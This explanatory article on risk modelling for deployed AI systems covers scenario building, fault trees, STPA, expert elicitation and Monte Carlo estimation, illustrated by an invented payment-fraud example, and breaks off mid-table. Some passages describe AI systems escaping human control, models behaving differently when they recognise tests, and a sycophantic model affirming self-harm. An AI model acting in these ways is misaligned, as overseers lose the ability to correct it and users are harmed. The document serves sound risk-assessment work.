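# Risk modelling for deployed AI systems: from harm scenarios to the choice of evaluations

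## What risk modelling is and how it differs from testing a model

Risk modelling means working out how a deployed AI system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how large it would be. An analyst starts from a specific scenario, such as criminals using a language model to defraud companies, divides it into steps and makes an estimate for each step. The result is a probability and an amount of harm, measured in units that matter outside AI research, such as deaths or money lost in a year.

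Testing a model is narrower than risk modelling. Researchers set the model tasks and record how well it does. Structured tests of this sort are called evaluations, and companies and governments partly rely on them when deciding whether to release a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A worrying test result is evidence about only one part of the danger. Evidence about the other parts has to come from elsewhere, and the methods for producing it are new. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reported no consensus on what the state of the art is, although European rules already call for developers to use it.

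### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk modelling takes its vocabulary from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of possible harm. For an AI model, it is typically a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. Harm is the damage that results, and risk combines that harm with the likelihood that the hazard will cause it. The standard illustration comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat because the liner provides better safeguards. The paper gives a rough equation, risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, and concludes that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero. Similarly, an AI model with the same capability carries a different risk when its developer restricts who may use it.

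They then made the idea exact. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example of a risk triplet, with a fire or explosion as the scenario, a likelihood of 0.01%, and consequences that include $100,000 of damage and two injuries. In the same notation, a hazard is the pair (s, x), which is the scenario and its consequences without a likelihood. A claim that an AI system is dangerous therefore describes a hazard rather than a risk if it gives no likelihood, however alarming the scenario.

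Many engineers use a shorter formula, probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* lists it as a common definition, with units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion and a sure loss of $1 million each year both average $1 million a year, yet few people would treat them alike. Their alternative is a curve, which shows probabilities that can't be recovered from an average. The analyst lists the scenarios from mildest to worst and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. With more than one kind of damage, the curve becomes a table or a surface. In one such table, for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, the estimated chance that at least one person would receive a specified small dose of radiation was about 12 in a million.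 The estimated chance that a thousand or more people would each receive at least a thousand times that dose was about 2.6 in a million.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrated against a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Probabilities in this sense express incomplete knowledge, so analysts can use them even when data are scarce. Most AI scenarios have few or no precedents, so most probabilities in an AI risk model are degrees of belief, and analysts with different information can reasonably disagree about them.

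An old objection to risk modelling is that the list of scenarios never ends, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" with its own probability, and by pointing out that unlisted scenarios affect every alternative, including doing nothing. This answer is weaker for AI than it was for reactors, because part of their evidence for judging the "other" category was that nothing in it had happened yet, and a newly trained model has hardly any track record.

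### Wider and narrower definitions of risk modelling

Kaplan recalled that a Society for Risk Analysis committee spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and asked authors to explain what they meant by the word. "Risk modelling" also needs a definition. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the term for two exercises done together. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. They argue that each depends on the other, because estimates made without scenarios leave out whole routes to harm, and a decision-maker needs estimates to weigh one risk against another or against the benefits of a release.

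The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI defines risk modelling more narrowly. Its glossary describes systemic risk modelling as a structured process "aimed at specifying pathways" by which a large-scale risk from a model might come about. Developing the scenarios on which the modelling builds and estimating the probability and severity of the harm are separate measures. The Code therefore separates three tasks that Touzet and colleagues treat as one activity. A developer's chapter on "risk modelling" can fit the Code's definition without containing any numbers. The wider definition is more useful for deciding about a release, since a pathway without an estimate is only the first term of the triplet.

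"Threat modelling" overlaps with both. Touzet and colleagues treat it as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary intends the harm. The Code's drafters acknowledged that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity: studying a system from an attacker's point of view. Developers use the term more loosely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes misuse threat modelling as identifying concrete, plausible ways threat actors could use a model's capabilities to cause severe harm. This is close to the Code's sense of risk modelling, but it excludes accidents and need not include an estimate.

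### What older industries combine

Risk modelling comes from fields where failures can kill people or ruin banks. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to split a nuclear accident into smaller events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. American regulators also require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) convert this limit to once in 114,155 aircraft-years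 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Banks estimate the distribution of their possible losses, and regulators also require them to show that they would survive a prescribed recession.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound most of the ways their systems fail, as Jackson and colleagues point out, whereas a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings. Touzet and colleagues still want fixed guarantees for the most severe AI risks, but they concede that nobody can supply them for current models, which developers train on data rather than design part by part. For now, AI risk modelling relies heavily on probability estimates, though the field has little history to base them on.

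### Why a capability score is an input

Murray and colleagues build their models of AI-assisted attacks from four quantities, and multiplying them shows where a test result fits:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

This product is an average, so it has the drawback Kaplan and Garrick described. Murray and colleagues therefore carry a range for each quantity through the calculation and report a spread of outcomes. A test of the model's skill at a task bears most directly on the probability of success, and usually on only part of that, because an attempt has several steps. The score doesn't measure how many people would try, what defences they would meet or how much harm a success would do to the victims. Two models with the same score can carry very different risks if one is open to everyone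 and the other only to vetted customers. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as input parameters to a risk model, not its output.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that whether attackers adopt an AI tool depends on whether it cuts costs, lets an operation grow, helps beginners or gets past defences. How much harm follows depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials or money. Experiments had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and another count fell sharply when a free domain-name service closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that the difficulty of writing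 emails had probably not been what limited phishing. Fluency may be the wrong thing to test, since some scammers are thought to write implausible messages on purpose to find the most gullible recipients.

These figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that adoption might just be slow, so the example does not show that today's models add little to fraud. It does show that when a model scores highly on a task, a risk modeller should check whether the task was difficult or expensive enough to limit attackers in the first place. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the same reasoning to chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. The models complied with most of 100 realistic prompts, and their answers were moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, lower than the compliance rate alone might suggest, because the answers gave attackers limited practical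 advantage and limited scope for damage.

Tests can also understate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an episode from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, in GPT-4o. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. This harm depended on the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, and required no attacker or unusual skill. A capability test does not measure propensities, because it tests what a model is able to do.

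A low score can be stronger evidence about risk than a high one. Google DeepMind's researchers typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary skill. This works because a model that cannot help with a step where attackers need help contributes almost nothing to that scenario, whatever the other quantities are. But the argument requires a test that would have found the skill if the model had it. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes inferring real-world harm from test results as difficult in general, partly because real tasks have fuzzy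 objectives and partly because few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants.

### Risk models and safety cases

A risk model also differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Someone writing a safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. The result can resemble a scenario broken into steps, but Touzet and colleagues explain that a risk modeller follows events in causal order and tries to cover the important ways harm could occur, while a safety case writer looks for the minimum evidence that would make the claim credible. A safety case can therefore be logically compelling and still omit a route to harm that nobody examined. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy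 Leveson, who warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is.

Risk models and safety cases work best together. If a developer claims in a safety case that it has identified, estimated and reduced every key hazard, the scenarios and estimates in a risk model are evidence for the first two parts of that claim, and tests of the safeguards are evidence for the third. A safety case can also improve the risk model, because a well-chosen defeater (a reason the safety argument might fail) may turn out to be a scenario the risk model is missing. Touzet and colleagues advocate risk modelling, and they perhaps draw the contrast a little too sharply, since some safety cases already attach probabilities to their claims. Even so, an argument for safety is hard to assess without some independent account of what could go wrong.

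### The working cycle

In outline, the work goes round in a loop:

1. Choose a scenario: who or what turns the hazard into harm, against whom and how.
2. Break the scenario into steps and quantities, such as attempts per year and the chance that each step succeeds.
3. Estimate each quantity without the AI model and then with it, and state how uncertain each estimate is.
4. Choose the evaluations that would do most to reduce the uncertainty that matters for the decision, and settle in advance which results would change it.
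5. Run them and turn the results into new estimates for the steps they concern.
6. Revise the scenario, the steps and the decision, and do so again when new evidence arrives after release.

Touzet and colleagues found that attempts to quantify AI risk tend to focus on whatever researchers can already measure, without a detailed scenario to show whether it matters. Murray and colleagues consider the steps of risk modelling useful even before anyone attaches numbers, because they provide a shared structure for organising benchmark scores, trials with human participants and incident reports. Numbers make the last step possible, which is checking the risk model's predictions against what happens. If a risk model predicts that damages will rise tenfold over the baseline and the yearly figures do not move, its builders have a definite error to look for. A prediction that damages would rise "significantly"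 would not have given them one.

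## Turning a named risk into scenarios and steps

"Cyber offence" is too broad to have a probability, so an analyst has to narrow it to specific scenarios. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the threat or hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. Any broad risk contains far more scenarios than a team can model, so the team starts by choosing a few.

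### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI build their list by combining actors, targets and means of attack. They prefer established classifications so that other teams can repeat the exercise. For cyber offence, they suggest a five-level scale of attackers from the research institute RAND, which runs from amateur hobbyists to the priority operations of the most capable states. Targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as finance and health care, and means of attack come from a Google DeepMind study of real incidents. This gives 560 combinations.

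They then narrow the list of combinations, keeping those that are typical of the actor and have been common in the past, with a few novel features added for variety. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. Finally, they check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI helps attackers. A model may improve an attack by supplying a skill the attackers lack, let the same people launch more attacks, or make a new kind of attack possible, for instance by overwhelming defences that used to be sufficient. Without this check, the list could describe existing cybercrime accurately but still be a poor guide to what an AI model adds.

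*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method and ended with nine scenarios, after several rounds of revision with four cybersecurity experts. Nine is a small number to represent all of cyber offence. Murray and colleagues accept that a release decision needs scenarios that represent a large enough part of the risk, and that they gave up breadth for the detail needed to estimate each scenario. The nine results don't add up to the total cyber risk. An analyst who wants to compare one of them with an overall risk limit must first work out how much of the wider category the scenario represents, then scale the limit down accordingly.

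These principles include no scoring rule, and selecting for history conflicts with selecting for novelty, so another team could follow them and arrive at a different nine. Anyone judging a finished risk model should therefore ask to see the rejected combinations and the reasons for rejecting them.

### A wider search

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) search more systematically in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapt the kind of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study applied to nuclear accidents, and start from the AI system instead of from known attackers. They divide the system's characteristics into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the tools, access and settings that let the system act) and impact domains (the parts of life where harm occurs). These four categories contain ten groups and about 60 "aspects", such as deductive reasoning, the release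 process and individuals' privacy.

An assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible. The system may cause harm through competence, by doing something dangerous well, or through incompetence, by doing something useful badly. SaferAI's cyber scenarios all begin with a human attacker, so they leave out most harm from incompetence. The assessor then traces each route forwards from the capability to the harm, and backwards from the harm to what it would require. More thorough assessments also cover interactions between aspects.

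The number of scenarios grows quickly. One scenario of each kind for 60 aspects makes 120, and 60 aspects form 1,770 pairs. Murray and colleagues describe the result as systematic but potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less depth on each scenario, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity without requiring a detailed model of it.

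Expert reviewers liked the approach, but the spreadsheet that implements it was still in early user testing when the paper appeared. Nobody had yet compared what different teams find with it, so the argument for its wider coverage is based on its design. The two methods work well in sequence. A broad search supplies candidates that are missing from the history of attacks, and SaferAI's filters then help decide which ones to model in detail.

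### Four ways to lay out a scenario

An invented example will show how the main tools differ: organised fraud groups use a language model to trick companies into sending a supplier's payment to the wrong bank account.

A **fault tree** starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. In the invented example, a company pays a fraudster, which requires a convincing request AND an approval. The request can come from an address that imitates the supplier's OR from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox. The tree shows the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Both cut sets here include the approval, so a safeguard there would block both routes.

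An **event tree** runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard. In the invented example, the initiating event is the arrival of a fraudulent request. The tree branches on whether the clerk rings the supplier on a known number and, if not, on whether the bank stops the payment. The branches end in a fraud caught early, money recovered or money lost. In a factory, the initiating event might be a broken component. For AI, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project page for Wisakanto and colleagues' method, suggests events such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour, or a sudden jump in capability. Analysts often combine the two trees, using a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

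A **bow-tie** diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at one critical event. In the invented example, that event is an employee approving the false payment. The supplier check goes on the left, among the barriers that might prevent the approval, and the bank recall goes on the right, among those that might limit the damage. The diagram makes it easy to see when all the safeguards are on one side.

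**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** rests on a different idea of how accidents happen. An analyst using it looks for unsafe control actions, meaning decisions or interventions that cause harm in a particular situation, and doesn't assume that any part has failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four stages:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
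2. Map who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. Work out how each control action could become unsafe.
4. Develop loss scenarios that explain why someone or something might take that action.

In STPA, "hazard" means a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

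*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe control action: the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the context and the hazard it leads to. In the invented example, the controller is a finance manager and the action is approving a payment. The error is giving that approval, the context is that nobody has confirmed the supplier's new bank details, and the hazard is that company money is committed to an unknown account. The manager may assume that the clerk has checked the details, while the clerk assumes that the manager will. The email filter, the accounting software and the bank have all worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

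STPA is most useful for finding steps that a fault tree would miss, which the analyst can then add to the risk model. It doesn't produce probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate those by other means.

### Rules for combining steps

Once a scenario has steps, the analyst needs rules for combining their probabilities. If an attacker must succeed at every step, the steps form an AND:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

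Each p here is the chance of succeeding at a step given success at all the earlier ones. If the attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the routes form an OR. When they succeed or fail independently,

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

The formula works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one. Murray and colleagues add a rule for exclusive choice, where taking one route rules out the others. Their example is a thief who can smuggle data out over the network or through an insider, but can't risk exposure by doing both. They describe the rule in words, and ordinary probability supplies the formula:

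P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Each w is the chance that the attacker picks that route, and the w's add up to one.

The estimated chance of success depends on the rule used to combine routes. Suppose one route works half the time and another works one time in ten. An attacker who needs both succeeds 5% of the time, and one who can try both succeeds 55% of the time. An attacker who must choose one, and picks the better route three times out of four, succeeds 40% of the time. Access to an AI model can change how often attackers choose each route (w) as well as how often it works (p), because a route that used to be too difficult may become the one they prefer.

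Steps shared between paths are a common source of error. Suppose two ways of making contact each work half the time, and both lead to the same approval step, which also works half the time. Each complete path then has a 25% chance, and combining the two with the OR formula gives about 44%. This is too high, because an attempt that fails at the approval step fails on both paths. Combining the two ways of making contact first gives 75%, and multiplying that by the 50% chance of approval gives the correct figure of 37.5%. Murray and colleagues likewise calculate shared steps directly. When one cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several steps, an analyst can add it to the model as a quantity on which all of them depend.

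Standard versions of the OR rule include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modelled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged that they hadn't included every path. Leaving the term out can only lower the estimated chance that an attack succeeds.

### How finely to split a step

Smaller steps are easier for experts to judge because there is less to weigh at once. They are also easier to match to benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills. The finished model shows which steps contribute most to the risk.

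But splitting a step can make the estimate worse. Specialists often know roughly how frequently a kind of attacker gets into a kind of network without being able to list every way in. If the analyst replaces that judgement with a list of routes, the estimate leaves out any route missing from the list. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same sub-step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen. Splitting steps also gives the experts more work. Murray and colleagues ask for estimates of each parameter at about five levels of AI capability, so a model with 20 such parameters needs about 100 estimates from each expert in each round.

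They use these rules to decide where to stop:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures every way AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths.
- Leave out anything that helps the attacker but isn't necessary for success.
- Leave out a step if it would fail for a reason that an earlier step already covers.
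- Don't split a step if choosing particular sub-steps would add more error than one overall estimate. This usually happens when data exist on how often the step succeeds but not on how.

The rules against unnecessary and duplicate steps prevent an error that always lowers the risk estimate. Every extra step in an AND chain multiplies the result by a number below one. Three superfluous steps, each with an 80% chance of success, cut the estimate almost in half. A long, detailed chain can therefore look more careful than a short one while understating the risk.

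### The structure of the invented fraud example

In the scenario for the invented example, an organised fraud group picks a company, imitates one of its suppliers by email and persuades staff to send a payment to an account the group controls. The harm is the money companies lose this way in a year. Following SaferAI's approach, the model separates the number of groups from the number of attempts each group makes, because AI could attract newcomers to this kind of fraud or speed up the groups already in it.

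| Quantity in the invented example | What the analyst estimates | How an AI model might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups (G) | Fraud groups active in a year | Newcomers can do without skilled members |
| Attempts (A) | Companies each group targets in a year | Research and writing take less time |
| Profile the firm (p₁) | Chance of learning who its suppliers are and who approves payments | The model gathers and sorts public information |
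| Enter the correspondence credibly (p₂) | Chance that staff accept the group as the supplier, given p₁ | Messages match the supplier's style and history |
| Get a payment approved (p₃) | Chance that the company sends the money, given p₂ | The model answers questions quickly and plausibly |
| Move the money before recall (p₄) | Chance that the bank can't recover it, given p₃ | The model helps to plan transfers |
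| Loss (L) | Money lost in each successful fraud | The group finds larger payments to redirect |

All four steps must succeed, so they form an AND chain:

expected loss per year = G × A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × L

The boundaries in this invented model follow from the stopping rules. Writing a fluent email isn't a separate step, because a clumsy message would already count as failing to enter the correspondence credibly. Laundering the money afterwards isn't a step either, because the company has lost the money whether or not the group can spend it. Hijacking the supplier's real mailbox would need different skills and lead to a different sequence, so it belongs in a separate scenario.

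The analyst needs to define an attempt just as carefully. In the invented example, an attempt begins when the group chooses a company. A count of fraudulent emails would include only groups that had already finished their research, so multiplying that count by p₁ would count the research hurdle twice.

The formula also wrongly treats its quantities as independent. Companies usually check large payments more closely than small ones, so a higher L tends to go with a lower p₃. The simplest remedy is to limit the scenario to a range of payment sizes that receive similar checks. A link between the chance of success and the number of groups is harder to remove, because easy profits attract new groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models also leave out this link.

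### Scenarios without an attacker

The steps in the fraud model follow the order in which criminals have to act. Cyber analysts can take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and no human attacker supplies the steps. No comparable catalogue records how AI systems have escaped control, and a capable system might find a route that its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees can fall short because AI systems can create new ways to fail.

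Murray and colleagues believe their method can still work for loss-of-control scenarios, since these also have an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. But they have tested it in depth only on cyber offence, and they note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. Fraud exists without language models, so an analyst can estimate how much a model adds to it, whereas loss of control could not happen without the AI system, so all of the estimated risk is due to the system.

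The number of attempts is also hard to define. An analyst could instead count opportunities, such as the tasks in a year in which an AI agent could take a seriously unsafe action. That count could then be multiplied by the chance of such an action per task and the chance that oversight fails to stop it. But a million tasks run by copies of the same model are not independent trials, because the copies share their flaws and one unusual situation could bring out the same behaviour in many of them at once.

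Analysts can also develop scenarios with STPA, which begins with the people and systems that are supposed to keep control. One safety constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. An analyst can look for actions that would break this constraint, such as a developer giving an agent new permissions before updating the monitoring. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that badly timed control actions could be particularly hard to overcome when an AI system acts much faster than its human controllers. For example, a supervisor might be right to stop an agent but decide to do so too late.

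Each of these findings suggests something to test, such as how quickly staff notice and halt an agent that exceeds its permissions, but none shows how likely the agent is to try. For now, a loss-of-control model can have a well-reasoned structure, but there is little or no data to support several of its most important probabilities.

### The bias towards familiar scenarios

Methods that select scenarios partly by their history will tend to miss new ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Experts had suggested that AI could produce combinations in which everything is new, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms. Murray and colleagues replied that the bias might be justified over the period they were considering, the next 12 months, because novel scenarios probably made up a fairly small part of the risk.

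That was in December 2025, so the 12 months are now almost over. Models released in 2026 can do considerably more than the ones the cyber study used for its estimates of current AI, so the same reply can't justify using the same nine scenarios for a model released today. Even at the time, it was hard to separate the familiar from the novel. The methodology paper cites a November 2025 report in which the AI company Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Espionage is an old aim, but an AI system that organises the work is a new kind of participant, with no obvious place on a scale that ranks human attackers by skill and resources.

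The reply also depends on how an analyst measures "a small part of the risk". Novel attacks could be a tiny share of incidents and still cause a large share of the harm. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those separately. Simply counting attacks would favour the familiar scenarios, so a fair check of their reply would sort the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 by actor, target and means, then add up the losses from those that none of the nine scenarios covers.

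A team choosing scenarios could reserve one or two places for combinations with no history, taken from a broad search like Wisakanto and colleagues'. It should also date the list and schedule a new selection, which may need to happen sooner than 12 months if a much more capable model appears.

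## Estimating likelihood and harm for each step

Once the steps are settled, an analyst estimates each parameter twice, once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The first set of estimates gives the baseline risk. The analyst subtracts this from the total risk given by the second set and attributes the remaining harm to the model. Records of past events can support much of the baseline, but the second set rests mainly on expert judgement because it has to be ready before the model's release, when nobody has seen its effects.

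### The baseline

Murray and colleagues begin with base rates, meaning how often events have happened in the past, and add case studies and incident reports. For the nine cyber models, they took figures from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model in full.

In the invented fraud example, suppose, based on this research, that 200 fraud groups each target 50 companies a year. A group has an 80% chance of learning what it needs about a company, then a 10% chance of entering the correspondence credibly, a 25% chance of getting a payment approved and a 50% chance of moving the money before the bank recalls it. A successful fraud costs the company $100,000 on average.

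chance that an attempt succeeds = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.01

baseline loss per year = 200 × 50 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $10 million

Real data are rarely available for every figure in such a calculation. Attackers publish little about their work and almost nothing about their failures. Victims often don't disclose attacks because they want to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, so the probability that an attacker passes a particular step is among the hardest figures to find.

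The total is sometimes easier to estimate than the individual steps. In the invented example, banks might have records of the 100 successful frauds a year. But those records would fit both 200 groups making 50 attempts each with a 1% chance of success and 100 groups making 20 attempts each with a 5% chance. The choice between these sets of figures affects the estimate of how much harm AI adds. If AI attracts 100 new groups as active and skilled as the existing ones, losses rise by half under the first set and double under the second.

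A baseline without AI is also getting harder to observe. Murray and colleagues mostly used data from the two or three years before their study, and argued that few attackers were using AI then. Jackson and colleagues expect records of unassisted attacks to become scarce as more attackers use AI, so trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift. Analysts must now choose between old records, which reflect old defences, and recent ones, in which some attackers already had AI help. Treating the recent records as free of AI understates the uplift.

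Biological attacks present a different difficulty because there have been so few of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on biological risk have no database of attacks comparable to those for cyber, and must reason about events that have not occurred. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of recent attacks does set an upper limit on the baseline, though a loose one. If nothing of a given kind has happened in 50 years, the yearly chance was probably below 6%, since a 6% chance would have produced 50 quiet years in a row less than one time in twenty.

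### What a test result implies for a step

To estimate a parameter for attackers who have the AI model, the analyst needs to link test results to what attackers achieve. Murray and colleagues do this by arranging a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picking about five, spread from easy to hard. For each task, they ask experts how likely attackers with full access to the model would be to succeed at the step if that task were the hardest the model could do. A task counts as the hardest if the model solves it and easier ones more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder. The experts also consider what else such a model could probably do.

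The experts' answers are points on a curve relating test performance to the parameter, and the analyst interpolates between them. The analyst can then convert a new model's benchmark result into a value for the parameter without another panel. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of a single step, the development of malware. Its experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI and estimated how that chance would change at five levels of difficulty.

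For the later cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Most of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers.

The curve is least reliable when the benchmark has little in common with the step. The cyber models use these benchmarks even for steps that depend on social engineering (manipulating people), which neither benchmark tests. In the invented fraud example, an expert would have to use a model's skill at hacking tasks to guess how often accounts staff would mistake its emails for a supplier's, so the estimate would mostly reflect the expert's opinion of AI in general.

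Ranking tasks by difficulty also causes problems. Different models pass tasks in different orders, so a capability level defined as "everything up to this task" may not match any real model. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, but a task can take a long time just because it is tedious.

### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collect the experts' answers with the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which specialists give estimates in rounds and revise them after seeing the group's reasoning. The four stages are:

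1. Each expert studies the risk model and the evidence alone, then gives estimates with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the results, concentrating on the largest disagreements. In the cyber study, forecasters with strong track records led this discussion.
3. Each expert gives a second set of estimates, again alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or change an answer.
4. The analyst combines the second set.

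For each quantity, an expert gives a three-point estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. The expert then states how confident they are, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the range before the confidence level helps to reduce overconfidence, which is common when people have to give a range for a preset confidence level, such as 90%.

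Expert elicitation is slow, and experts are hard to recruit. The cyber study used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI capability. To save effort, the panel skipped parameters whose baseline probability was already at least 85%, since AI could raise it only slightly.

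The experts' answers varied in quality. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel should usually be less sure, and so give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert put a parameter at a third of its baseline value, perhaps having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The panel also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

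### From three-point estimates to a total

An analyst can't simply multiply the best guesses together. A best guess is the value an expert thinks most likely, and the average of everything the expert considers possible may be quite different. Suppose an expert in the invented example thinks the average loss per fraud is most likely $60,000, but could be as low as $20,000 or as high as $340,000. The PERT distribution, a standard curve for three-point estimates, has this mean:

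mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

= ($20,000 + $240,000 + $340,000) ÷ 6 = $100,000

The long upper range pulls the mean well above the best guess. If the expert isn't certain of the range, the analyst moves the end points until the curve matches the expert's stated confidence. Murray and colleagues model quantities with PERT curves and probabilities with beta distributions, which stay between zero and one.

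Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves by repeated random draws:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw one value for every parameter from that expert's curves.
3. Put the values through the risk model to get a yearly harm.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and sort the results.

The sorted results show how probable each level of harm is, much like Kaplan and Garrick's curve. In the invented example, suppose the experts agree that the AI model would double the number of attempts each group makes. They give a probability of 5/6 that it would make no difference to a group's chance of entering the correspondence credibly, and 1/6 that it would raise that chance from 0.10 to 0.40. Everything else stays fixed to keep the arithmetic short.

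| Quantity in the invented example | Baseline | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 |
| Profile the firm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
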